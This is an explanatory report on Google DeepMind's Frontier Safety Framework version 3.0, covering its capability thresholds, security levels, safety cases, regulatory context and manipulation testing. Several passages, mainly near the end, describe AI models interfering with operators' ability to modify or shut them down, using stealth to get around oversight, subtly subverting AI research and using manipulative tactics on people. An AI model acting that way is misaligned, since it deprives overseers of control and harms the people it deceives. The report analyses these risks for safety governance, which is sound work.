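# Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (September 2025)

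## What is the Frontier Safety Framework, and why did Google revise it?

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google's set of rules for deciding when an AI model is capable enough to contribute to severe harm, and what the company must do before releasing it. The rules apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability, such as Google's Gemini series. Version 3.0 came out on 22 September 2025. Four Flynn, Helen King and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, announced it in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). On 17 April 2026, Google replaced version 3.0 with version 3.1, which added lower thresholds for less extreme harm.

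Google started the framework voluntarily, and its own staff decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. But by the time version 3.0 appeared, Google had signed a European code that required such a document, and California was a week away from requiring one by law.

### How the framework works

Google first traces a foreseeable path from a model to severe harm, such as a small group using it to build a biological weapon, then identifies the minimal set of capabilities the model would need to contribute to that harm. That set is a Critical Capability Level (CCL), the point at which a model without added safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) included misuse CCLs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.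 It also included CCLs for machine learning research and development (ML R&D), meaning AI that speeds up or automates building better AI. Google sketched further CCLs for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, but labelled them illustrative.

Early warning evaluations estimate how close a model is to a CCL. Because a model can improve between assessments, Google sets an alert threshold below the CCL. A model that reaches this threshold may reach the CCL before it is tested again. Testers try to equip the model with scaffolding, the software and tools that let it do more than it could alone, because people will build such systems once the model is released. If progress is shrinking the safety margin, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold.

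Tests for a skill such as hacking have to err on the side of caution, because outsiders might work much harder than Google's testers to draw that skill out of a model. But Google does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort than it does into speeding up AI research, so for ML R&D it may base the alert threshold on the progress it observes among its own researchers instead of on test scores.

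A model that reaches an alert threshold has not necessarily reached the CCL. Google analyses how close the model is, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. If the model is far from the CCL, the plan may only call for more testing. Otherwise, it will mostly consist of safeguards against theft of the model and safeguards on its use.

What Google wants to keep from thieves is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Google DeepMind therefore recommends a security level for each CCL apart from the misalignment ones, on a scale aligned with that of the research institute RAND:

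- Level 2 may include control over who has access to the model, physical security and detection of suspicious activity. Google recommends it for the CBRN, cyber and manipulation CCLs.
- Level 3 adds measures to stop any one person from reaching the weights alone. It applies to models that substantially accelerate AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, glosses this level in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as preventing theft by most malicious attackers.
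- Level 4 adds isolation of the weights and stronger data-centre security. Google recommends it for models that could fully automate the work of its AI research teams.

The numbers stand for security goals. Google adopted RAND's principles but not its concrete checklists, so two companies at "level 3" could have rather different security measures. Google recommends a low level for CBRN despite the stakes because it reasons that the poorly resourced people who would gain most from a model's help are unlikely to be able to steal one, and that heavier security slows innovation. It also holds that these recommendations will do little good unless the whole industry follows them.

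Deployment mitigations, the safeguards on a model's use, include safety training, monitoring and user verification. To show that these are adequate, Google's staff write a safety case, an assessable argument that the severe risks tied to the model's CCLs have been reduced to an appropriate level. The evidence can include how often the protected model refuses dangerous requests and how well it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. Google can also argue that its release adds little risk because a competitor already offers the same capability with weaker protection. An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before external release.

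Google uses these steps to decide whether a model meets its risk acceptance criteria, the conditions under which it treats a model's risk as acceptable. A model that has reached no CCL automatically meets the criteria for severe risk. A model that has reached a misuse or ML R&D CCL can meet them if Google judges that the safeguards on its use and the protection of its weights are adequate. Google DeepMind acknowledges that these assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

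### Versions 1.0 and 2.0

The framework's basic scheme appeared earlier, in the UK government's 2023 *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Under this scheme, called "responsible capability scaling", a developer specifies risk thresholds in advance, commits to safeguards at each one, and is prepared to pause if the safeguards are missing. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, described version 1.0 as following this approach when they published it on 17 May 2024. Version 1.0 covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and ML R&D. They considered the risks to be beyond the models of the time and aimed to have the framework fully working by early 2025.

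Four days later, around an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Google was one of the 16 original signatories, according to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. The companies promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. They would set thresholds at which such risks become intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how they planned to stay below them. They would not develop or deploy a model if nothing could keep its risks below the thresholds. The commitments were voluntary and let companies define thresholds by capability, as Google had just done. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

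Google published version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, the week before the Paris summit opened. By then it had used the framework to evaluate Gemini 2.0. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) lists the main changes: a recommended security level for each CCL, a single procedure, centred on a safety case, for safeguards on deployed models, and a first approach to "deceptive alignment", the risk of an AI system deliberately undermining human control. Google also removed the autonomy domain and moved most of its content into the new section on deception.

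Tom Lue, then Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, gave a further reason in Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). He said the tests and safeguards had to change because models had begun to gain ability from extra computation while answering, not only from training, and because AI agents were on the way.

### Google's reasons for version 3.0

Flynn and colleagues explained the next revision in fairly general terms. They said Google had learned from putting the earlier versions into practice, had kept working with experts in industry, academia and government, and wanted to take account of evolving best practice. They gave no examples of tests that had gone wrong or rules that had proved unworkable, so it is hard to tell which lessons they had in mind.

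They gave more specific reasons for the two additions that drew the most attention. The manipulation threshold built on Google's own research into how generative AI manipulates people. The longer treatment of ML R&D came from a worry about models that can accelerate AI research. Such a model is dangerous in the wrong hands, but it might also act in ways nobody directed, and its developers would probably have made it part of the process that produces their next models.

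Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) ends with a list of five things the company aimed to address in future work. The list is a useful check on this account because Google wrote it seven months before version 3.0.

Google most clearly kept its word on new risks by adding harmful manipulation as a domain. It had also raised the possibility of higher CCLs within the existing domains, but version 3.0 has none. To model risks more precisely, Google rewrote most of its thresholds and reported that it had developed specific scenarios for each domain. It did not publish the scenarios, even though the CBRN threshold depends on "reference scenarios", so outsiders cannot verify much of the added precision.

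Google only partly kept its promise of a broader approach to ML R&D. In version 2.0, it wrote that models capable of speeding up AI development might require measures beyond security and deployment safeguards, so that social institutions could keep up. In version 3.0, it extended safety-case reviews to large-scale internal deployments, which matters because a model that speeds up research can do damage without being released to customers. But these reviews are still a deployment safeguard, and Google proposed no measures to help institutions keep up.

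The other two items changed less. In both February and September, Google said it was "actively researching" approaches for models whose dangerous reasoning escapes monitoring. Google had also wanted to get better at estimating what abilities various threat actors could draw out of a model, but the sentence on equipping models for tests is unchanged in version 3.0. Google's testers may well have improved their methods between the two versions, but the framework doesn't show whether they did.

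### The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

Between the two versions, on 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act began to impose obligations on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the planned start of enforcement. The European Commission published a voluntary code on 10 July 2025 to help companies comply (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The code's safety chapter concerns only the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". The chapter's chairs named Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example.

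Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company Alphabet, announced on 30 July that Google would sign the EU AI Code of Practice, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and exposure of trade secrets could chill AI development in Europe. Google was among the first 26 signatories the European Commission named on 1 August, according to a second Euronews report by Kroet (2025). Version 3.0 of the framework appeared about seven weeks later.

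Signatories covered by the safety chapter commit to having a framework of their own. The text, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists what they must put in it, including:

- measurable tiers for each main risk, defined by capability, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached;
- the safeguards that each tier would call for;
- estimates of when the company expects to pass the highest tier it has reached so far;
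- who in the company is responsible for what, and how it will update the framework.

They must reassess the framework at least once a year after putting a model on the market, give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy, and proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. They must cover four risks: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

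Google mentions neither the Code nor the AI Act in version 3.0 or its announcement, so the Code's influence is an inference, but the wording strongly supports it. Google changed version 2.0's "powerful capabilities" to "high-impact capabilities", the AI Act's term. It undertook to assess whether the framework was fit for managing "systemic risk", and to revise it early if there were reasonable grounds to believe that its adequacy, or Google's adherence to it, had been "materially undermined". The Code sets the same test in nearly the same words. Version 3.0 also uses "post-market monitoring", the Code's name for watching a model after release, and both texts refer to safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". Flynn and colleagues described misaligned models in terms very close to the Code's definition of loss of control. Similar language appears throughout the sample framework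 that METR had drawn up that August, mainly from the Code.

The Code probably influenced the manipulation threshold too, but it can hardly be the only cause, since Google had done its own research on manipulation and had already said it would look for new domains.

Version 3.0 also does not match the Code at every point. It does not estimate when Google's models will reach the next tier, and it sets no acceptance criteria for the misalignment CCLs, although loss of control is one of the Code's four compulsory risks. However, the Code obliges signatories to publish at most a summary of their frameworks, so the AI Office may hold a fuller version. METR also classes AI research capabilities under loss of control, so Google could point to its ML R&D thresholds, which do have acceptance criteria.

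California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a week after version 3.0 came out (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies in full to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Google's revenue is far higher, and its largest models very probably pass the computing test. The law requires such companies to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, their thresholds and safeguards, their use of outside assessors, how they protect unreleased weights and how they handle risks from internal use (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

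SB 53 lets companies set their own thresholds. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Manipulation is not on this list, so SB 53 is probably not the source of Google's new manipulation threshold.

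Frameworks like Google's at least partly influenced California's law. Legislators noted in the act that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but found the reporting too inconsistent to rely on. From 2026, a large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its own framework. It must also review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Version 3.1 was Google's first revision after the law took effect.

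## What changed between version 2.0 and version 3.0?

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) described most critical capability levels (CCLs) in terms of what a model could help someone do, and gave rough figures for two of them. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) bases the misuse CCLs on how much harm would result and removes the figures. It also requires safety cases for more kinds of release, sets out Google's conditions for accepting risk, and cuts several passages, including one about pausing.

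The table compares the CBRN, cyber and ML R&D thresholds, with some wording shortened. It leaves out harmful manipulation, which had no counterpart in version 2.0.

| Threshold | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | Can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", substantially increasing the ability to cause "a mass casualty event" | Gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", causing "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Level 2 in both |
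| Cyber autonomy | Can "drastically reduce the cost" of complete cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations, for example by automating them | Removed | Level 2 in version 2.0 |
| Cyber uplift | Can significantly assist with high-impact attacks, cutting costs or resources by "an order of magnitude or more" | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | Level 2 in both |
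| ML R&D uplift, renamed acceleration | "Can or has been used" to speed up AI development, so that progress is substantially faster ("e.g. 2x") than in 2020–2024 | "Has been used" to speed up AI development, so that progress is substantially faster than "historical rates" | Level 3 in both |
| ML R&D autonomy, renamed automation | Can fully automate "the AI R&D pipeline at a competitive cost" | Can fully automate what "any team of researchers at Google" working on AI capabilities does, at roughly comparable total cost | Level 4 in both |

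The security levels stayed the same until April 2026, when Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) raised level 2 to a new "level 2+". The new level adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

### CBRN and cyber thresholds

The old CBRN threshold covered helping a poorly resourced attacker with dual-use protocols, which are scientific procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses. The new one also covers attackers with medium resources, and it no longer specifies the kind of help, so advice on planning an attack could count too. But the help must now add expected harm "at severe scale" in Google's unpublished reference scenarios.

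Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose an attack would kill 10,000 people, and a model raises the yearly chance of it from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. The additional expected harm is 10,000 × 0.002, or 20 deaths a year. It is unclear whether that would reach the CCL, because Google gave no figure for "severe", and the word could apply either to the attack, which is plainly severe, or to the 20 expected deaths.

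The inputs to such a sum are also not well known. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says the company estimates the harm in each CBRN scenario using published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement. The company called the results "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data, but still found them useful for deciding which scenarios deserve most attention.

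Google dropped the cyber autonomy threshold in version 3.0 without giving a reason. In version 2.0, Google had noted that people with limited expertise could already attack poorly defended organisations, and that the danger of automation was that it would make such attacks cheap and numerous. Version 3.0 would cover a wave of automated attacks on small firms only if it met the remaining threshold, for "high impact" attacks.

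Version 3.0 removed that remaining threshold's tenfold cost test and changed its baseline. Version 2.0 compared a model's help with what attackers could do using AI tools from 2024. Version 3.0 compares it with what they could do without generative AI, so help that was available in 2024 now counts towards the threshold. The new baseline makes the threshold easier to reach, but the requirement of severe harm may make it harder.

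Google's testers still estimate cost reductions. For the Gemini 3 Pro assessment, Google DeepMind studied at least ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and split each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. One or two experts per case estimated what each phase had cost, and Google estimated how much of the phase AI could foreseeably automate. Google still uses these estimates in its decision, but outsiders no longer know how large a cost reduction would make a model reach the threshold.

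### AI research thresholds

Version 2.0 treated ML R&D as a misuse risk, mainly that someone would steal or abuse a model that speeds up AI research and use it to build other dangerous systems. Google DeepMind gave the subject its own section in version 3.0 because much of the danger can arise without any malicious outsider. The scenarios it later listed include misuse, researchers relying on an AI assistant that subtly subverts their work, a few countries or companies gaining destabilising power, and progress moving too fast for human oversight to keep up.

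The safeguards changed accordingly. Besides measures against misuse, Google DeepMind suggested limiting what a model can do in its working environment, monitoring and auditing its actions, and training it to behave as intended. A safety case for such a model has to address whether the model itself could get around these measures.

The acceleration threshold has become less specific with each version. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind (2024) described a model that "could" significantly accelerate research if widely deployed, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. Version 2.0 changed the example to doubling the pace of AI progress as a whole. Version 3.0 gives no figure and doesn't define the period covered by its baseline of "historical rates". If that period includes recent years, the baseline will rise as AI progress speeds up.

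The doubling was only an example and would have been hard to measure, but it gave readers a rough idea of how large a change Google was worried about. Google DeepMind has since explained that it does not calculate the harm from ML R&D because the scenarios are abstract and have no historical precedent, so it set these CCLs "in a holistic sense" at the point where it thought models would need stronger safeguards.

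The switch from "can or has been used" to "has been used" may matter more. Under a literal reading, a model that could double the pace of research would not reach the CCL until someone had used it to do so, and by then the harm that the safeguards are meant to prevent could already be under way. The alert threshold should give earlier warning, and Google has not waited for a measured speed-up in practice. It concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the acceleration CCL because the model scored below the warning level for automation. Still, the old wording explicitly covered a capable but unused model, and it is hard to see what Google gained by removing "can".

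The new automation threshold is easier for Google to check, since the company knows what its research teams do and what they cost. But "any team" could mean one team or every team. If automating one team is enough, the threshold is lower than the old one, which required automating the whole research pipeline. If every team must be automated, the two thresholds are similar. Google kept its level 4 recommendation and almost all of the reasoning behind it, which suggests that "any team" means every team.

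Google added an argument against setting security above level 3 for acceleration. It expects faster progress to come from systems of models built into research workflows, so someone who stole only the model weights would gain less.

### Which releases need a safety case

Under version 2.0, Google's governance body had to approve a safety case before a model at a critical capability level (CCL) reached "general availability". Google DeepMind defined this as public release for production use without significant restrictions on users or uses. A restricted preview did not need this approval. Version 3.0 requires approval before any external deployment. This closes a fairly large gap, because a few hundred early users can include someone dangerous.

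For the ML R&D CCLs, the requirement also covers large-scale deployment inside Google. Version 3.0 does not define "large-scale", and the size of a deployment doesn't reliably indicate its risk, because a handful of AI agents with access to Google's training systems could do more damage than thousands of copies answering employees' questions. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind replaced "large-scale" with "high-risk" and gave automating ML R&D and building internal security infrastructure as examples.

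The timing of the internal review is also a problem. The review applies only once Google has determined that a model is at an ML R&D CCL, but the only full risk assessment that version 3.0 requires for every new frontier model is tied to the model's first external release. Google said it would carry out parts of the assessment throughout development, but it set no deadline before internal use. In version 1.0, Google had planned tests for every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure of the resources behind a model) and every three months of fine-tuning. It had already replaced this schedule with "regularly" in version 2.0.

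### When Google accepts a risk

Version 3.0 adds risk acceptance criteria that treat developing a model separately from deploying it. If a model reaches a misuse CCL, Google can keep developing it and using it internally as long as Google judges the weights to be secure enough. Google needs adequate deployment safeguards only for external release. If a model reaches an ML R&D CCL, Google also needs these safeguards for large-scale internal use.

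Google DeepMind can count a model as "secure enough" if its security meets the recommended level or matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if Google DeepMind decides that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. Version 3.0 introduces the conditions with "if, for example", which leaves room for other grounds. Version 3.1 deletes "for example", so the list looks more like a complete set.

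The most contestable part is the marginal-risk argument, which lets Google count a rival's equally capable but less protected public model as a reason to release its own. This is one of five considerations listed for a misuse safety case. The others are how much the safeguards reduce the risk, how likely misuse or safeguard failure is, how widely Google will deploy the model, and how often related incidents have happened.

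The argument is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them, and each can cite the others as justification. A second dangerous model can also add risk, for instance if it is cheaper or if the first company later improves its safeguards. Google could consider these effects, but version 3.0 does not require it to.

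Google left the argument about other developers' models out of the considerations for deploying models at an ML R&D CCL. That makes sense, since a rival's badly supervised research model does not make Google's own any safer. The argument does apply to security in every domain, and there Google loosened the condition for using it. Version 2.0 allowed lower security if similar, widely available models had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Version 3.0 allows it if similar public models have weaker security, so Google no longer needs any sign that those models are harmless, only that they are easier to steal.

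In version 3.0, Google DeepMind also promised to update the framework at least once a year, whereas version 2.0 had promised only periodic review. Google DeepMind released version 3.1 within seven months, but changed "updated" to "reviewed" in the promise.

### What Google removed

Version 3.0 removed version 2.0's statement that the response plan "may involve" putting a model on hold. Version 3.1 does not include it either. Version 1.0 had said that if a model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready, Google "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise testing.

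This changes little for deployment, because Google must still hold back a model at a CCL until its governance body finds the safety case adequate. It matters more for development. The acceptance criteria imply that Google should not continue developing a model whose weights are poorly protected, but Google never says that it would stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, still lists version 3.0 among those with conditions for halting development. That is defensible if the security criterion counts as such a condition. Google's promise in Seoul not to develop models whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds also still stands, although it is voluntary and is not part of the framework.

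Version 2.0 named three bodies that might approve a response plan once a model reached an alert threshold: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was applying the framework. Version 3.0 refers only to "the appropriate governance function", so outsiders can't tell who is responsible for a decision, though this doesn't show that Google abolished or weakened the councils. Google also dropped the requirement that the response plan itself be approved, so the first formal sign-off described in version 3.0 comes later, with the safety case.

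Version 3.1 has a short governance section but names no councils. A member of GovAI, a research organisation, complains in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the framework still does not specify who can block a deployment.

In version 2.0, Google warned that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Google removed this warning in version 3.0, which made the framework firmer because the company no longer reserved the right to abandon all of it if competitors did less. Competitors' behaviour can still influence individual decisions through the marginal-risk argument.

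### A hypothetical model at the CBRN threshold

Suppose Google trains a model that is unusually good at biology. Before first releasing it externally, Google's staff test it with multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and experts try to get information from it that would help with an attack and that they could not have found on the web. Google's experts judge that the results reach the alert threshold. They have to decide what counts as an early warning because version 3.0 does not give a score for it.

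The staff then assess how close the model is to the CCL, consulting outside experts if they think it necessary. They conclude that the model is still some way from reaching it. The response plan calls for more frequent tests, and Google releases the model with safeguards chosen as a precaution. The framework does not require a safety case at this stage.

Some months later, an improved version gives much more complete instructions. Because its abilities have grown materially, Google assesses it again, this time for whether it would help attackers enough in the reference scenarios to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Staff can measure the accuracy of the model's answers, but they have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how many more would succeed, and how much damage they would do. Google DeepMind calls the result a "holistic, expert-led decision". If the experts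 cannot rule out that the model has reached the CCL, Google's stated practice is to apply safeguards anyway.

In this example they conclude that it has. Google checks that the weights have level 2 protection, which allows development to continue. Its staff add filters, monitoring and user verification, then try to break through them. They might find that the model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and that a skilled tester needs two days to find a jailbreak. Version 3.0 sets no minimum for either measurement, so someone still has to judge whether the results are good enough.

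If the governance body finds the staff's safety case inadequate, Google cannot release the model externally. It can improve the safeguards or propose a smaller, private deployment, which would still need approval but would count as less risky. If a rival then publishes an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, the case for Google's release becomes stronger, even though Google's model has not changed. Google can release the model once the governance body is satisfied. It then keeps monitoring the release, and any material change to the safety case goes back for review.

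Google had already faced a similar case under version 2.0. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), fifteen internal and external experts tested that model on specific attack scenarios and estimated how much it would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success. They found that it helped substantially at some stages, which was one of the main reasons Google decided the model had reached the CBRN alert threshold. Google couldn't yet rule out that the model had reached the CCL itself, so it added safeguards, and the Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed a safety case before launch. Google DeepMind later reported that further analysis had shown the model to be below the CCL.

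### Sharper focus or fewer measurable tests?

Flynn and colleagues wrote that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that deserve the strictest governance. A good argument for this is that a model can answer difficult biology questions without making a weapon much easier to build, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. A threshold based on harm pushes Google to look for better evidence. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google considered early results from a randomised trial in which novices worked in a real laboratory, some with AI models and some with only the internet.

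The old wording was also less measurable than it looks. "Significantly assist" and "substantial increase" are matters of judgement, and version 2.0 had no casualty figure for a "mass casualty event". The clearest loss is the tenfold cost test for cyberattacks, which outsiders could compare with Google's results. Under the EU code that Google had signed, risk tiers should be measurable, but only someone who knows the scenarios and what "severe" means can measure "additional expected harm at severe scale".

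The new thresholds are probably also higher. Google DeepMind had said that it chose its CCLs to be conservative, and that it was unclear how far they would translate into real harm. It removed that statement in version 3.0. In November 2025, it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CBRN alert threshold, even though the older Deep Think had reached the previous one. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about the same on a test of virology troubleshooting. Changes to some of the tests may explain part of the difference, but Google DeepMind also described the updated framework as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

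Raising the threshold may have been right if the old one was producing false alarms. Google also kept its CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. But version 3.0 did not require a safety case for safeguards on models below the Critical Capability Level (CCL), so their adequacy depended on Google's ordinary release process. Version 3.1 partly addressed this by adding a lower CBRN threshold for "significant but not severe harm", which triggers a formal assessment of the remaining risk, though it still does not quantify "significant" or "severe".

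## How does version 3.0 deal with manipulation and with models that resist control?

In version 3.0, Google made harmful manipulation a full risk domain, with a critical capability level (CCL) that it tests its models against. It was more tentative about models that resist human control. It kept two thresholds from version 2.0 but loosened the requirements that apply when a model reaches them, and it put its firmer requirements in the rules for models that can speed up AI research.

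### The manipulation threshold

A model reaches the manipulation CCL if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". This must also reasonably result in additional expected harm at severe scale. Google DeepMind called this threshold exploratory and warned that it might change substantially.

"Systematically" implies that the model can change people's beliefs and behavior reliably, not just those of an occasional gullible user. The change must be large and affect what people do as well as what they think, so a model that shifts survey answers but not how people vote, spend or look after their health would not meet the threshold. The harm must come through interactions with the model, so the threshold seems to cover a chatbot that talks someone into a ruinous investment, but not a model that writes fake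 news for others to post.

Version 3.0 does not name the high-stakes contexts. For the Gemini 3 Pro assessment, Google DeepMind chose the areas where its experts thought severe harm was "least remote". It also separated two kinds of harm, following El-Sayed and colleagues (2024). Process harm is the damage to a person's autonomy when a model bypasses their reasoning. Outcome harm is the harm that results, such as lost money, illness or damage to democracy. Google DeepMind counts only outcome harm towards the CCL, so a model that routinely deceived people would not reach it if the consequences were minor.

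As with the CBRN and cyber thresholds, Google gives no figure for "severe" and measures the added harm against a world without generative AI. It classes manipulation as misuse, meaning that a person uses the model to manipulate other people. A model that manipulated people for its own ends would count as misalignment.

Google recommends only security level 2 for a model at this threshold. It reasons that the harm would build up slowly and that society can defend itself against large-scale manipulation, so stronger security would not justify hindering innovation. This argument is fairly convincing for public campaigns, which journalists and online platforms can spot and answer. It is less convincing for private conversations, because each target sees only their own. If the model's weights had been stolen, Google could not recall them once somebody noticed the pattern.

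OpenAI, by contrast, had dropped persuasion from the tracked categories of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, explaining that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria for severe harm. It planned to handle them through its rules on political use, investigations of misuse and work with others on society-wide solutions. The two companies may not have disagreed much about the facts, since Google also thinks that manipulation causes harm slowly, but Google still committed to testing for a severe version of the risk.

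### How Google tests for manipulation

Google's largest published work on manipulation, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), came six months after version 3.0. It reported nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers first measured each person's attitude to a topic, then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group used no AI, one talked to a model explicitly instructed to manipulate them, and one talked to a model without those instructions. Afterwards the researchers measured attitudes again, gave participants a chance to act on their views, and told them what the study had been about.

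In the finance studies, participants made decisions in simulated investment scenarios. In the health studies, the researchers tracked which dietary supplements participants preferred. The models were least effective on health, and success in one area did not predict success in another. That supports Google's decision to define the threshold by context, but a reassuring result about supplements is therefore little evidence of safety in elections or investment fraud. The models used manipulative tactics most often when told to. Some tactics seemed more likely than others to lead to harmful outcomes, although King said this needed more research.

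King also cautioned that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Researchers also can't ethically try to manipulate people into giving up their savings or medical treatment, so they have to test at far lower stakes than those in the threshold. Google was still working out how to study conversations about deeply held beliefs, where people may be easier to influence.

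The company had used a smaller study of the same kind to assess Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. It recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, an online research platform. A chatbot talked to 421 of them, with instructions to win them over to a given position and a choice of optional manipulative tactics. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Google DeepMind measured belief change on a numerical scale, and behaviour by whether people were willing to sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

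It expressed the results as odds ratios. Suppose 20% of flashcard readers sign a petition and 30% of chatbot users do. The odds of signing are 20 to 80 in the first group and 30 to 70 in the second, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean the chatbot made no difference.

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro both beat the flashcards on most measures, and the differences were statistically significant. Google found no significant difference between the two models. In a separate test, mostly of simulated conversations, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, even when told only to help the user decide. Google saw no sign that the additional cues made it more effective, and concluded that the results were not near the alert threshold and that the model had not reached the CCL.

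That verdict is hard to check because Google does not state how large an effect would trigger the alert. The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't help much either. The CCL measures harm relative to a world without generative AI, so a model no more persuasive than the last one could still reach the CCL if the last one did too. And in a study of this size, a modest difference between two models might not be statistically significant.

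### Could persuasion studies show that a model has reached the threshold?

Flashcards are also a fairly weak baseline. Someone who wanted to manipulate people without generative AI could hire skilled persuaders, so outperforming a set of written arguments does not show how much a model adds to what they could already do.

The Gemini 3 Pro results suggest that current models can influence behaviour as well as beliefs. But a statistically significant effect can be very small if the study is big enough, and the threshold requires a large effect.

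Severe harm is even harder to show this way. Signing a petition or giving to a cause is not a high-stakes loss. Google's measures of belief and behaviour also do not distinguish people the chatbot tricked from people it persuaded with good reasons.

To judge whether such effects reach the CCL, Google would have to estimate how many people a manipulator could reach, how long the effects would last and what the targets would then do. Experiments can help with some of these estimates, but predicting what the targets would do is mostly a matter of judgement. Version 3.0 also does not specify whether "substantially" refers to individuals or to the population. A shift of one point among tens of millions of users could decide a close election, yet it would hardly be a substantial change in any one user's beliefs.

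The safety organisation FAR.AI has instead tested whether models will try to persuade people of extreme positions when asked. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several rivals did so almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics, and less often on plainly harmful ones. GPT and Claude models have since improved, while Gemini has got worse. These results reflect badly on the models' safeguards, but they cannot show that a model has reached the CCL, because a model that tries to persuade people may fail and Google defines the CCL without counting safeguards.

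The outside testers Google engaged for Gemini 3 Pro reported more favourable results. They ran about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and threats to democracy, and found a low overall rate of overtly harmful responses. Both findings can be true, because a model can argue politely for a conspiracy theory without writing anything overtly harmful.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about eleven pages to assessing the model against the manipulation CCL, and has a separate part on outside testing. But its chapter on misuse safeguards covers only cybersecurity and CBRN threats. Given FAR.AI's results, it would have been useful for that chapter to cover manipulation too.

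### Did version 3.0 newly cover models that resist shutdown?

Version 3.0 does not mention shutdown, and its two thresholds for models that might undermine human control were already in version 2.0. Press reports in September 2025 nevertheless said that Google had extended the framework to models that might resist being shut down. These reports had some basis in the announcement of version 3.0, in which Flynn and colleagues wrote of misaligned models that might interfere with operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

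Both thresholds concern instrumental reasoning, or working out steps that serve a goal. Almost any useful model does this, but Google worries that a model could work out how to weaken human control as one of those steps. The thresholds depend on a model's situational awareness (its ability to work out and use relevant facts about where and how it is running) and its stealth (its ability to get around basic oversight).

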